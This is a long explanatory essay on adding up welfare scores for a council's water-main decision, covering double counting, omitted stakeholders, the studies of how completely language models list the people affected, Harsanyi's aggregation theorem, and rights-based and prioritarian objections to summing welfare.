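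Including every feeling also means counting prejudice and malice. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a prejudiced majority upset just by knowing that a small minority lives among them. If the majority is large enough, removing the minority could increase the utilitarian total. On the water-main figures, if each of the 2,000 residents disliked the traders and felt 0.3 a day better for seeing their shops struggle, their pleasure would cancel the traders' entire loss of 24,000. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that such cases are too fanciful to test a moral theory. Chang answers that smaller prejudices could change real decisions, and would exclude malicious satisfactions. A council that follows Chang should openly acknowledge that it is making a moral decision about whose feelings deserve weight, instead of describing the exclusion as a correction for double counting.

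### Checks and what they miss

Overlapping groups are the easiest source of double counting to catch. The program can give each person an identifier, or divide the town into groups that can't overlap, such as "traders who live on the street" and "traders who live elsewhere", and then check the head counts against the population. But even a perfect list of people won't show that somebody has scored a trader's lost income and distress separately, or that a mother's score includes her son's loss.

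The council can also adopt a rule that the scorer rates only final effects on welfare. Lost income, noise and crime would appear in the description of a person's day but would not have their own lines. This would have prevented the extra −2 for the traders. But people disagree about which effects are final. Someone who thinks health is good in itself, apart from how it feels, will want both health and happiness in the sum. The rule can also drop a harm from the total if the council removes the line for lost income and nobody has described what the loss does to the traders.

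Prompts that state the outcome as certain keep probabilities out of the scores. The question about the patient would begin "The ambulance arrived late, and she is now seriously disabled", and would ask about one day. To test this, the council can vary the probability given elsewhere in the background material and see whether the score changes. The prompt still leaves out the fear that a risk causes in advance. People on the street who worry every day about a late ambulance suffer even if no ambulance is ever late, so that worry needs its own score in every outcome.

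Comparing the parts with the whole can catch overlaps that nobody thought of. The scorer gives one score for a trader's whole day, including the lost income and the worry, and the code compares it with the sum of the separate scores. If the separate scores add up to −6 and the whole day gets −4, somebody should look for an overlap.

A gap can also have other causes. HM Treasury notes that support from family and friends reduces the harm from losing a job, so a person's real loss may differ from the sum of its parts. The sum also counts an offset once for each part, which can create a gap even if none of the parts overlap. Agreement between the two versions is weak evidence against double counting, because the scorer may have included a relative's loss in both. And since the check covers one person at a time, it can't detect two actions that each get credit for the same result.

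When the two figures disagree and nobody can tell why, the single score for the whole day is probably safer. One trader's day contains no large numbers for a model to neglect, so MacGregor and Armstrong's results give little reason to split it. The code can still do the arithmetic for the 150 traders and the forty days.

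## What happens when the list of outcomes or people is incomplete?

The aggregator adds up only what is on the list, so leaving out a person or an outcome has the same effect as giving it a score of zero. Someone checking the table can find a loss that was counted twice, but they can't detect a missing one from the table alone, because the total looks just as precise without it.

Suppose the day closure sends 20,000 drivers on a detour that leaves each of them 0.02 a day worse off for 40 days. On the council's scale, 0.02 is a fiftieth of a heavy cold. Including the drivers lowers the day closure's total by 20,000 × 40 × 0.02 = 16,000, from −24,584 to −40,584. The night works, at −33,000, are then the better plan. The council's check on which inputs could reverse the choice would have missed this, because the program can only vary inputs it has.

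An overall judgement can also overlook the drivers. But a model that has read a lot about road closures may give traffic some weight without mentioning it, while a decomposed estimator gives no weight to an effect that isn't listed. Each omission therefore distorts the estimate more in a decomposed estimator, although having to write a list may make omissions rarer.

### The car that wouldn't start

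People are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. The classic evidence is an experiment on fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by such a failure were delayed by the causes in each branch.

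One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The removed causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch's share should have risen by the amount the full-tree group gave those causes.

| Who | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
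|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues called them almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for the students, though only 29 mechanics took part. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

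Later experiments found the same pattern. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, including that people don't think of causes they can't see. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

The estimator can make this problem worse because it checks that the probabilities add up to 1. If the list has no "other" entry, all of the probability of the missing outcomes has to be assigned to the listed ones.

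Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked a route to disaster. Their categories make a useful checklist for whoever writes the list:

| What experts overlooked | Example | A question for the water main |
|---|---|---|
| How people respond to protection | Levees encouraged building on flood plains, so floods became rarer but average yearly losses grew | Will drivers avoiding the closure speed past a school? |
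| Slow, cumulative effects | Acid rain took much longer to notice than accidents to coal miners | Will shoppers form new habits and stay away after the street reopens? |
| One cause that disables several safeguards | A single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Could one burst pipe block both routes for ambulances? |
| Human error | Operators at Three Mile Island repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems | Could a tired night crew cut through a gas pipe? |

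### Rare and very large harms

People usually list the outcomes that seem most likely first, but each outcome adds its probability times its size to the sum. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 10 chance of a harm of 100, a 1 in 50 chance of a harm of 1,000 and a 1 in 250 chance of a harm of 10,000. These add 10, 20 and 40 to the expected harm. A list that excludes outcomes less likely than 1 in 100 would leave out more than half of the total.

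In the council's case, suppose that digging by day, when people use the most water, could lower the pressure enough to draw sewage into the pipes. If 50,000 people were ill for ten days at −6 a day, the harm would be 3,000,000. A chance of about 1 in 360 would reverse the choice. The council probably wouldn't learn of the risk from its own experience, because even at a chance of 1 in 300 per job, a hundred such jobs would have a 72% chance of passing without the accident.

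Records of past incidents can also leave out important outcomes. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates possible accidents from voluntary reports by aviation staff. These reports over-represent hazards that somebody noticed and survived, so catastrophes are under-represented. The researchers judged how realistic a generated accident was by its similarity to real events, and they acknowledged that this penalises plausible accidents that have never happened. A council that checked its list only against old incident reports would have the same problem.

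Some rare disasters do get listed, because dramatic ones come to mind easily. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated 564 yearly deaths from tornadoes in the United States, when the true figure was below 100, and 1,476 from diabetes, when it was 38,950. Their estimates closely followed newspaper coverage. Models learn partly from news, so they may also be more likely to list an explosion than a small daily loss to thousands of drivers.

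In DeLLMa, having too few factors lowered the models' accuracy in choosing a fruit by only 5 to 7 percentage points, but that was about a sixth of GPT-4's advantage over guessing and about three fifths of Claude 3's. The sample was too small for these fractions to be precise.

The fruit problems also lacked the features that make omissions dangerous. Leaving out a factor such as the weather made the forecast of a farmer's revenue less accurate, but it didn't remove thousands of people from the sum. No fruit had a small chance of losing the farmer a thousand times a normal year's income. The result gives some reassurance about choices with one beneficiary and ordinary stakes, but very little about the water main.

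### How complete are models' lists?

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, begin with an example close to the council's, in which a city might close two blocks to cars. They write that a model told to think step by step usually takes a side within a few sentences and rarely names the people affected. Their list of those affected includes delivery drivers, disabled people who need to reach the kerb, and residents who would lose parking, none of whom are in the council's table.

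Cooper and Velásquez then tested four models on 100 everyday dilemmas. When told to think step by step, the models named at most one affected party in 15% to 31% of cases. A prompt that required a list of stakeholders, along with consequences and uncertainties, cut this to about 1% or less, though an answer that names two people can still leave out many others. When they removed only the stakeholder instruction, one model named fewer people, so that instruction accounted for part of the improvement.

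*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compares models' answers and lists with philosophers' lists of what a good analysis of each of 100 dilemmas should cover. In open-ended answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 68% to 72% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance. When asked to write such a list, they covered 84% to 89%. Four small models improved more, from 54–58% to 81–86%. This is good evidence for a separate enumeration step, although another language model judged whether the points matched.

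The models did, however, miss some consequences that the philosophers listed. Zhu and Lazar took 100 cases in which the philosophers seemed to have added the most, and counted the points unique to each side across 11 models. The models had more than twice as many unique points overall, but many were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had 917 unique points and the models had 878. The philosophers more often added effects on careers, money and reputation, and effects on institutions and the public. A welfare estimator needs these specific consequences, and neither side listed all of them.

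Repeated runs can also give different lists. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 to list the stakeholders in a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres. Across 25 runs, it found an average of about 7 of the 12 stakeholders on the researchers' own list, but not always the same ones. Only NASA's administration and the mission's operations staff appeared every time. The model did well on people and organisations you could talk to, and poorly on the environment and outside systems, even though the prompt asked for both. ChatGPT-3.5 is now very old, but models still differ widely. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that the thoroughness of a standard hazard analysis varied more than threefold between models from five companies.

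The same paper shows why a well-organized list is weak evidence that nothing is missing. In its main analysis, each of the 15 hazards was linked to at least one unsafe action, and each of the 156 unsafe actions had a safety rule. The program's design guarantees these links, so they would have been just as complete if the model had missed half the hazards.

### AI critics at GiveWell

A model can also look for omissions in someone else's analysis. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a trial in six areas: water chlorination, child malnutrition, syphilis in pregnancy, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and bed nets. One model summarised the academic literature. Another read the summary and GiveWell's documents, drafted 20 to 30 criticisms, and selected about 15 that seemed new and important. GiveWell's researchers then judged them.

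About 15% of the criticisms were useful. Across the six areas, the researchers chose 17 issues to pursue, six of which they had not considered before. The other 11 were not in the documents the models had read, and GiveWell said in a forum discussion that they weren't in its public writing on those topics either, so the models probably found them independently.

Some of the 17 criticisms identified omissions that matter to a welfare sum. For example, where syphilis is rare, tests produce more false alarms relative to real cases, and women without the disease may face needless treatment and stigma. Another criticism was that malnutrition programmes may draw health workers away from other patients. GiveWell already knew about this possibility but had made no adjustment because it couldn't tell whether the programmes reduced or increased the use of other health services. An omitted effect adds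 nothing to the sum, whether someone left it out deliberately or nobody thought of it.

The models were much worse at estimating how large an omission was. They made claims such as "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%" without a sound basis. One model raised a reasonable worry that free chlorine might delay investment in piped water, but supported it by citing focus groups that had never taken place. The models were also no help in filtering their own criticisms.

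For a council, 15% might still be good enough. Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, which is worth spending if it reveals 20,000 missing drivers. GiveWell's informal impression in December 2025 was that newer models had raised the share to around 30%. The models helped most in areas GiveWell had studied least, and rarely found anything new about bed nets.

Neither percentage shows how many omissions remained. The models found syphilis studies that GiveWell had missed, but they also missed others that GiveWell found in a later search.

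### An entry for everything else

The obvious remedy is to add "anything else" to the outcomes, but it needs a probability and a score. If the probability is q and the total harm or benefit is X, the action's total becomes

(1 − q) × V + q × X,

where V is the total from the listed outcomes. If X is the average of the listed outcomes, nothing changes. If X is zero and q is the same for every action, all the totals shrink by the same percentage and the ranking stays the same. A catch-all with a bland default therefore looks prudent but has no effect on the choice.

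An unknown outcome can reverse the choice only if it is more likely or more harmful under one plan than the other. If its probability, q, is 2% under both plans, it would have to be about 412,000 worse under the day closure than under the night works to reverse the choice. That is 17 times the closure's total expected harm. The council can at least discuss whether such a large difference is plausible.

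Past projects are a better source for q than the scorer's intuition. If 6 of 200 earlier street works caused a serious harm that nobody had listed, 3% is a reasonable starting value for q, and the average size of those harms gives a value for X. But past projects are little help in estimating the chance of the rarest disasters. If none of the 200 had contaminated the water, the true chance could still be as high as 1.5%, by the usual 95% limit. Lowering that limit to 1 in 360, the chance that would reverse the choice, would take about 1,070 projects with no contamination.

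Having the scorer think of more possibilities before it estimates the catch-all may not help, because this can backfire in people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share. Producing the reasons felt hard, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

A catch-all outcome also doesn't cover missing people. The drivers lose time whichever outcome occurs, so they need their own group. But scoring "everyone else in town" as a group brings back the problem of offsets, and a scorer that answers in tenths would round the drivers' loss to zero. The council would do better to take the average delay from traffic counts, have the scorer rate a longer delay, and scale the score down. For example, if an hour's delay a day scores −0.12, ten minutes a day comes to −0.02.

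### More lists and separate jobs

Pooling lists from several runs finds more items than a single run does, as a study of a different task shows. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), models looked for false statements in answers about heart disease. A single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 errors that a later audit confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Only about 12% of the errors caught appeared in all three runs, so keeping only those that every run found would discard most of them. The true catch rates are probably lower, because the audit checked only questions that at least one run had flagged.

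The number of items that appear only once gives a rough idea of whether to keep going. This is the idea behind the Good–Turing method, which can also estimate the chance that the next animal in a survey will belong to a new species. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies it to language models and gives the formula

coverage = 1 − (items seen once) / (all sightings).

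In the most successful version of the cardiology search, three runs found 47 distinct errors a total of 73 times, and 27 of those errors appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next error found would be new was therefore 27/73, or 37%, so three runs were too few. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses an extended version of this estimate to predict how many new items another batch of queries would produce.

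These estimates need a lot of data. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) cites an upper limit of 1/n on the average squared error after n sightings, so the typical error could be as high as 13 percentage points with 60 sightings and 4 points with 600. The formula also assumes that sightings are independent, which isn't true of items in a single list written by a model, because the model avoids repeating itself.

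More importantly, the method estimates only what the model would add to the list if asked again, so it can't detect outcomes or people that no run would mention. If every run omits the drivers, coverage can still reach 100%. Using models from different companies, and asking bus operators and residents, reduces this risk more than running the same prompt a hundredth time. However, a longer pooled list is more likely to count an effect twice or to inflate the probability of whatever it divides most finely, so somebody has to merge overlapping entries before scoring starts.

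If separate models do the listing and the scoring, each has a narrower task, and GiveWell's experience suggests that listing and scoring are different skills. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes a multi-agent system that produced 31 criticisms, 28 of which passed the system's own checks. The system's maker admitted that the checks might be too lax, and a reader asked whether the gain came from using a different model. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which did better than its first attempt.

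Training a scorer to detect gaps solves a narrower problem. Yamin and colleagues found that models could learn to detect when a cost needed for a decision was missing, but their tests used a known set of outcomes, such as a student dropping out. A model that detects that the cost of a delayed ambulance is missing may still leave out the drivers.

### How large would an omission have to be?

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concedes that listing everyone whom a system indirectly affects "can seem like an intractable problem", and advises designers to identify the most consequential people early. Here, the gap between the totals sets a threshold for what counts as consequential. The council's choice would be reversed only if the harm left out of the day closure's total exceeded the harm left out of the night works' total by at least 8,416.

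| People left out | Loss per person per day, for 40 days, that reverses the choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21 |
| 150 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 |

Omitting ten people who are affected for forty days could not change the result, because each would have to suffer more than twice as badly as someone in severe and constant pain. Omitting a small nuisance to most of the town could change it, so the council should spend its time looking for large groups, such as drivers and bus passengers, and for effects that last for years.

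The same threshold works for unlikely outcomes. If someone dies 40 years early and would have spent those years at 5 above neutral, the loss is 73,000. A 1 in 100 chance of about 12 such deaths would reverse the choice, as would a 1 in 1,000 chance of about 115. An engineer may be able to rule out an accident of that size on a shopping street, even though nobody can list every possible accident.

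The threshold must be recalculated whenever the table changes. After the council scored each night with its history and scored the failing shops separately, the totals were −55,740 for the night works and −34,334 for the day closure, a gap of 21,406. Adding the 20,000 drivers to that version lowers the closure's total to −50,334, which is still better than the total for the night works. A further omission would then change the result if it lowered the closure's total by more than 5,406.

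## When should the total not settle the decision?

Someone can agree that the scores are accurate, the list is complete and every effect appears on it once, and still object to adding up losses across different people. In the original water-main table, the day closure wins only because the small losses of 2,000 residents add up to more than the larger losses of 150 traders.

### Why add at all?

Bentham gave instructions for the sum but no argument for adding in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The best-known argument came much later, when Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a sum from premises that don't mention one. They concern *prospects*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Greaves's version there are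 three:

1. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall obeys expected utility theory. This means that one can give each outcome a number so that the better prospect always has the higher probability-weighted average.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse for each person obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

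Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why addition follows. Suppose a council can help Ann, Bob, both or neither. In one prospect, a coin toss decides whether both get help or neither does. In another, it decides which of the two gets help. Ann has a 50% chance of help either way, and so does Bob, so by the third premise the prospects are equally good. By the first premise, their average values must then be equal:

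½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only).

If we set the value of helping neither to zero, V(both) equals V(Ann only) plus V(Bob only). The second premise gives each person a numerical scale, and the third ties V(Ann only) to Ann's scale and V(Bob only) to Bob's. Ann could still have more weight than Bob unless we add a premise of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare.

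Someone who values equality will reject the third premise and deny that the two coin tosses are equally good, because the first never leaves one person worse off than the other. The drawback is that a council that strictly prefers the first toss should accept slightly worse prospects for both Ann and Bob to get it.

The first premise has critics too. If there is one dose of a medicine and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is fairer. A defender of the premise can reply that unfair treatment itself harms Bob, and add that harm to the list of things to score.

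### Is utility the same as welfare?

The theorem adds up utilities, which represent how good various gambles are for a person. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities may not be proportional to welfare. If utility is the square root of welfare, two people with a welfare of 5 each have a total utility of 4.47, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have 3.16, even though total welfare is 10 in both cases.

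Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but show that the theorem still connects two seemingly separate questions. If a certain 5 is better for Ann than an even chance of 10 or 0, then an equal split between two people is better than an unequal one. The plain sum follows only if the certain 5 and the gamble are equally good for Ann. This equality looks implausible at first, since it makes playing double-or-quits with all one's welfare as good as keeping it. They suggest that risk neutrality may be privileged because it is symmetrical, but that is a rather weak reason.

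Another reply, from Greaves, is that "welfare" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, so measuring it by gambles settles what the word means. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start instead from an independent utilitarian ranking of options without risk, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the same sum.

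This makes the anchors more important for a decomposed welfare estimator. If the prompt defines −8 so that an even chance of it is as bad as a certain −4, Harsanyi's argument supports adding the scores. If −8 means "feels twice as intense as −4", adding the scores requires another assumption.

In AI research, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites the theorem to justify aligning language models with the average utility of their users. It shows that the standard training method can miss this target. If 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose 10, the average is −2.3, but the method still favours the option because it learns from which answer people choose. A welfare scorer trained on such choices could add the same error to the total.

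### Priority for the worse off

A council that wants to favour people who are badly off can apply a *concave* function to each person's level of welfare before adding. Such a function, like the square root, rises more slowly the higher it gets. Suppose the council can pay for home help for ten people in chronic pain, or for physiotherapy for eight healthier people. (The levels are inventions, with 0 as neutral.)

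| Programme | People | Level before | Level after | Plain gain | Gain in square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home help | 10 | 1 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Physiotherapy | 8 | 9 | 16 | 56 | 8 |

The plain sum favours physiotherapy, but the priority-weighted sum favours home help. The number of patients still matters, since both sums would favour physiotherapy if it had eleven patients.

The square-root weighting depends on where each person starts, but the water-main table gives only changes. If everybody starts at 9, the day closure is still better, with a loss of about 4,730 against 5,579 for the night works. If the traders start at 5 instead, the closure's loss rises to about 7,562 and the night works are better.

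A misplaced zero also distorts priority-weighted gains more than plain ones. Adding 2 to all four levels in the home-help table leaves the plain gains unchanged, but physiotherapy then wins the priority-weighted comparison by 7.4 to 7.2. The square root is also undefined for lives below neutral, so a council would need another concave function for them, such as 1 − e^(−level).

The effect on the three guarantees of proportionality depends on where the code applies the function. The next table starts from zero and shows how much a benefit grows when the number of people, the length of time or the probability quadruples.

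| What the code takes the square root of | Four times the people | Four times the time | Four times the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's welfare in one period | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One person's total over time | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| One person's expected total | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Everybody's total in one outcome | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first version keeps all three sensitivities and gives up only proportionality to severity. It can still rank risky options differently from the plain sum. Suppose every resident could have either a level of 4 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 9. The gamble has the higher expected welfare for each resident, at 4.5, but the code picks the certain 4 because its square root is 2, while the gamble's average square root is 1.5. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises would have to say that the certain 4 is also better for each resident.

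### Separate lives

Priority weighting still lets gains to some people offset losses to others. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, denies that justice allows sacrifices imposed on a few to be "outweighed by the larger sum of advantages enjoyed by many". He asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life. Harsanyi used a similar device, but gave the chooser an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that the chooser would maximise average utility. Rawls thinks people protecting their own interests would reject a principle that might give them worse life prospects just to increase a total. He thinks they would choose equal basic rights, and would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, especially the least advantaged.

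Code can imitate part of this by ranking options by the level of the worst-off person. Home help wins because it raises the lowest level from 1 to 4. But this ranking ignores how many other people benefit, so home help would win even against physiotherapy for a million people. Rawls was also writing about a society's main institutions, so his theory doesn't directly apply to a month of roadworks.

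Robert Nozick put the complaint more bluntly. A person may accept pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. But society consists only of individuals, not a larger person who gains when one member suffers for the others, and the member who suffers gets nothing back.

*sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes R. M. Hare's answer that equal concern for separate people means giving equal weight to everyone's interests. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) adds that people can think it worse for ten people to be harmed than for one to be harmed similarly without believing in a social super-person. These replies show that comparing harms across people makes sense, but not that the council may impose any harm that the comparison favours.

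### A right that is not for trade

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick starts from individual rights that limit how others, alone or together, may treat each person. Suppose the contractor could avoid both the night works and the day closure by digging through one family's garden, and the family has refused. If four people lose 20 a day for 30 days, the total is −2,400, far better than −24,584, so choosing by the plain sum would mean digging despite the refusal.

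The council could add a penalty of 50,000 for overriding a refusal. That would protect the garden here, but the code would still approve a plan that saves 60,000, and it would approve one trespass to prevent two others. Nozick called this kind of theory a "utilitarianism of rights", and held that rights limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations of rights. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because any plan with the slightest chance of a trespass would get a total of minus infinity, and the code couldn't rank those plans against each other.

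No weighting of welfare scores can express a right of this kind, but a program can enforce it with a separate rule that removes forbidden actions before adding up the scores. A person has to write that rule and decide how likely a violation must be before the rule applies. Many countries allow compulsory purchase with compensation, so the council would also have to decide whether the family's right is absolute. The duties in the W.D. program were not absolute, since a stronger duty could override each of them.

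### Many small losses against one grave one

In T. M. Scanlon's theory, an action is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered on its own, so a thousand trivial complaints don't add up to a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a man is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and freeing him would interrupt a football match with a huge audience. Scanlon thinks the station should free him however many people are watching.

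On the council's scale, a day of severe pain is −10, so an hour is about −0.42. Suppose the interruption lowers each viewer's welfare by 0.0001, the equivalent of a ten-thousandth of a day with a heavy cold. With more than about 4,200 viewers, the unweighted total is then higher if the man is left there. Priority weighting would raise that threshold but not eliminate it.

A threshold can prevent many small losses from outweighing a severe one. For example, the code could ignore any loss milder than 0.1 a day whenever someone else faces a loss worse than 5 a day. This gives up scope sensitivity for small losses, and also duration sensitivity if the code ignores them however long they last. In the previous section, 20,000 drivers losing 0.02 a day were enough to reverse the council's original choice. With the threshold, the code would ignore those losses even if 20 million drivers had them.

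Ignoring small losses becomes hard to defend when decisions repeat. If 500 separate policies each reduce the same people's welfare by 0.02 a day, those people lose 10 a day, as much as someone in severe and constant pain, but the threshold excludes each of these losses.

The rule also has to deal with risk. The day closure has a 1% chance of leaving a patient disabled. If any chance of a grave harm takes precedence over small losses, the rule excludes both the closure and the night works, since a tired crew might cut through a gas pipe. If the code multiplies the grave harm by its probability before applying the threshold, the patient's −8 becomes −0.08, and the threshold no longer protects the patient.

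### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Suppose a salesman claims that an experimental sensor in the new main has a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a discovery worth 10¹⁵ units of welfare. At those odds, the sensor's expected value is 1,000,000 units, about forty times the closure's total harm. If the true chance is 1 in a trillion, the expected value is only 1,000. Nobody has evidence that could show which probability is closer to the truth, but the choice depends on it.

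Ignoring every outcome less likely than 1 in a million would exclude the sensor. It would also make the estimate insensitive to probability below that line, and an outcome just above the line could be ignored if someone split it into two causes. The rule would ignore a thousand projects that each carry a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, even though their combined chance is about 1 in 2,000. Capping the total for any outcome at 1,000,000 would reduce the sensor's value to 0.001, but the earlier sewage accident, with a harm of 3,000,000, would then count the same as an accident a third as bad.

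A *risk-weighted sum*, of the kind the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, changes the weights on probabilities instead. The code starts with the total for the worst outcome. It then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious council might use r(p) = p².

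| Choice | Ordinary expected value | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Night works | −33,000 | −35,700 |
| Day closure | −24,584 | −25,162 |
| Experimental sensor | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

This version drops Harsanyi's first premise and gives up probability sensitivity. It shrinks unlikely benefits but nearly doubles the weight of unlikely disasters, which raises the disabled patient's contribution from 584 to about 1,162. So it doesn't help someone who worries that tiny chances of catastrophe will dominate every choice. It also doesn't fully stop the salesman, who can get back to 1,000,000 by claiming a discovery worth 10²⁴.

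### One long calculation or many short ones

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, compares two methods of making decisions that handle large speculative numbers differently. Sequence thinking means putting a best guess for each question into one model and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of each according to how robust it is. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that a cause is 100,000 times better gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times better.

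The essay compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccine charity's estimate by 50% twice, for weak evidence and doubts about the organisation. They cut the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves one part in 8,000. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher than the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts the space charity's high estimate as one point in its favour, but gives more weight to the vaccine charity's better evidence, organisation and track record.

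Karnofsky argues that cluster thinking usually leads to better decisions because one missing or badly estimated factor can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If one model in a combined forecasting system differs from the others by a factor of 10¹⁰, it probably contains a coding error. A drunk person with a clever argument for jumping off a roof should also distrust the argument, however large the supposed benefit. Shrinking a single uncertain estimate toward a prior is a similar precaution.

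These examples support caution about extreme results more strongly than they support caps in ordinary choices. A cap deliberately gives up scope sensitivity, and Karnofsky accepts that "the better organisation" might get as much weight as "200 billion times as important". He also admits that cluster thinking is hard to explain or criticise, and that sequence thinking is a good antidote to scope insensitivity. The two methods agree when the calculation is robust enough. The water-main calculation is much closer to that condition than an estimate of the value of colonising space, because the residents and traders can be counted.

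### How grantmakers use rough sums

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, estimated the return on possible health and welfare grants and compared most of these estimates with a bar of about 2,000 times the cost. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes the estimates as "one piece of a broader picture", which also included a grantee's leadership and track record, and possible benefits that are hard to quantify.

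The estimates also contain a concave function. Open Philanthropy valued a proportional rise of x in someone's income at $50,000 × ln(1 + x), so doubling an income was worth about $34,700 whether the person started on $500 a year or $50,000. The logarithm reflects the fact that an extra dollar does less for a rich person. It is not a priority weighting, which would give the poorer person's gain more weight even if both people gained the same amount of welfare.

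One grant paid for a trial of a cholesterol drug as an additional treatment for tuberculosis. The calculation assumed that a successful drug would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year, worth $54 billion, and that the research would bring that benefit forward by one year. With a total cost of $7 million and a 40% chance of success, the expected return was about 3,000 times the cost.

More than a year later, Open Philanthropy thought that its estimate of the chance of success should have been nearer 30%, that the grant might bring adoption forward by three years, and that widespread use might take 18 years instead of 8. On its original assumption that cases fall by 2% a year, these changes raise the return to about 5,700. The staff could correct each assumption because they had recorded it separately, instead of noting only that the trial looked promising.

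Outsiders can also check the numbers. A grant to develop a cheaper test for lead in paint had an estimated return of about 6,500. Open Philanthropy reported that the return would stay above the bar if any one input moved to the pessimistic end of its range. But if half as many countries adopt the test and its development deserves half as much credit, both within the stated ranges, the return falls to about 1,600, which is below the bar.

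An overall judgement of that grant would still depend on an assumption about how many countries adopt the test, but nobody else could see that assumption. The best reply to distrust of explicit totals is that they show their assumptions, although this helps only if somebody checks them. Karnofsky warns that when many inputs are guesses, it often seems possible to reach whatever conclusion one wants, and that intuitions about such inputs may be no better than an intuition about the whole choice.

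Explicit totals also make it clearer what overruling them involves. A councillor who accepts the original table but votes for the night works on welfare grounds is claiming that something outside the table is worth at least 8,416, or about 2,100 days of lost business for one trader. Colleagues can then ask what that is. If the councillor objects that the closure violates someone's right, the size of the gap is irrelevant, and the debate should be about the right.
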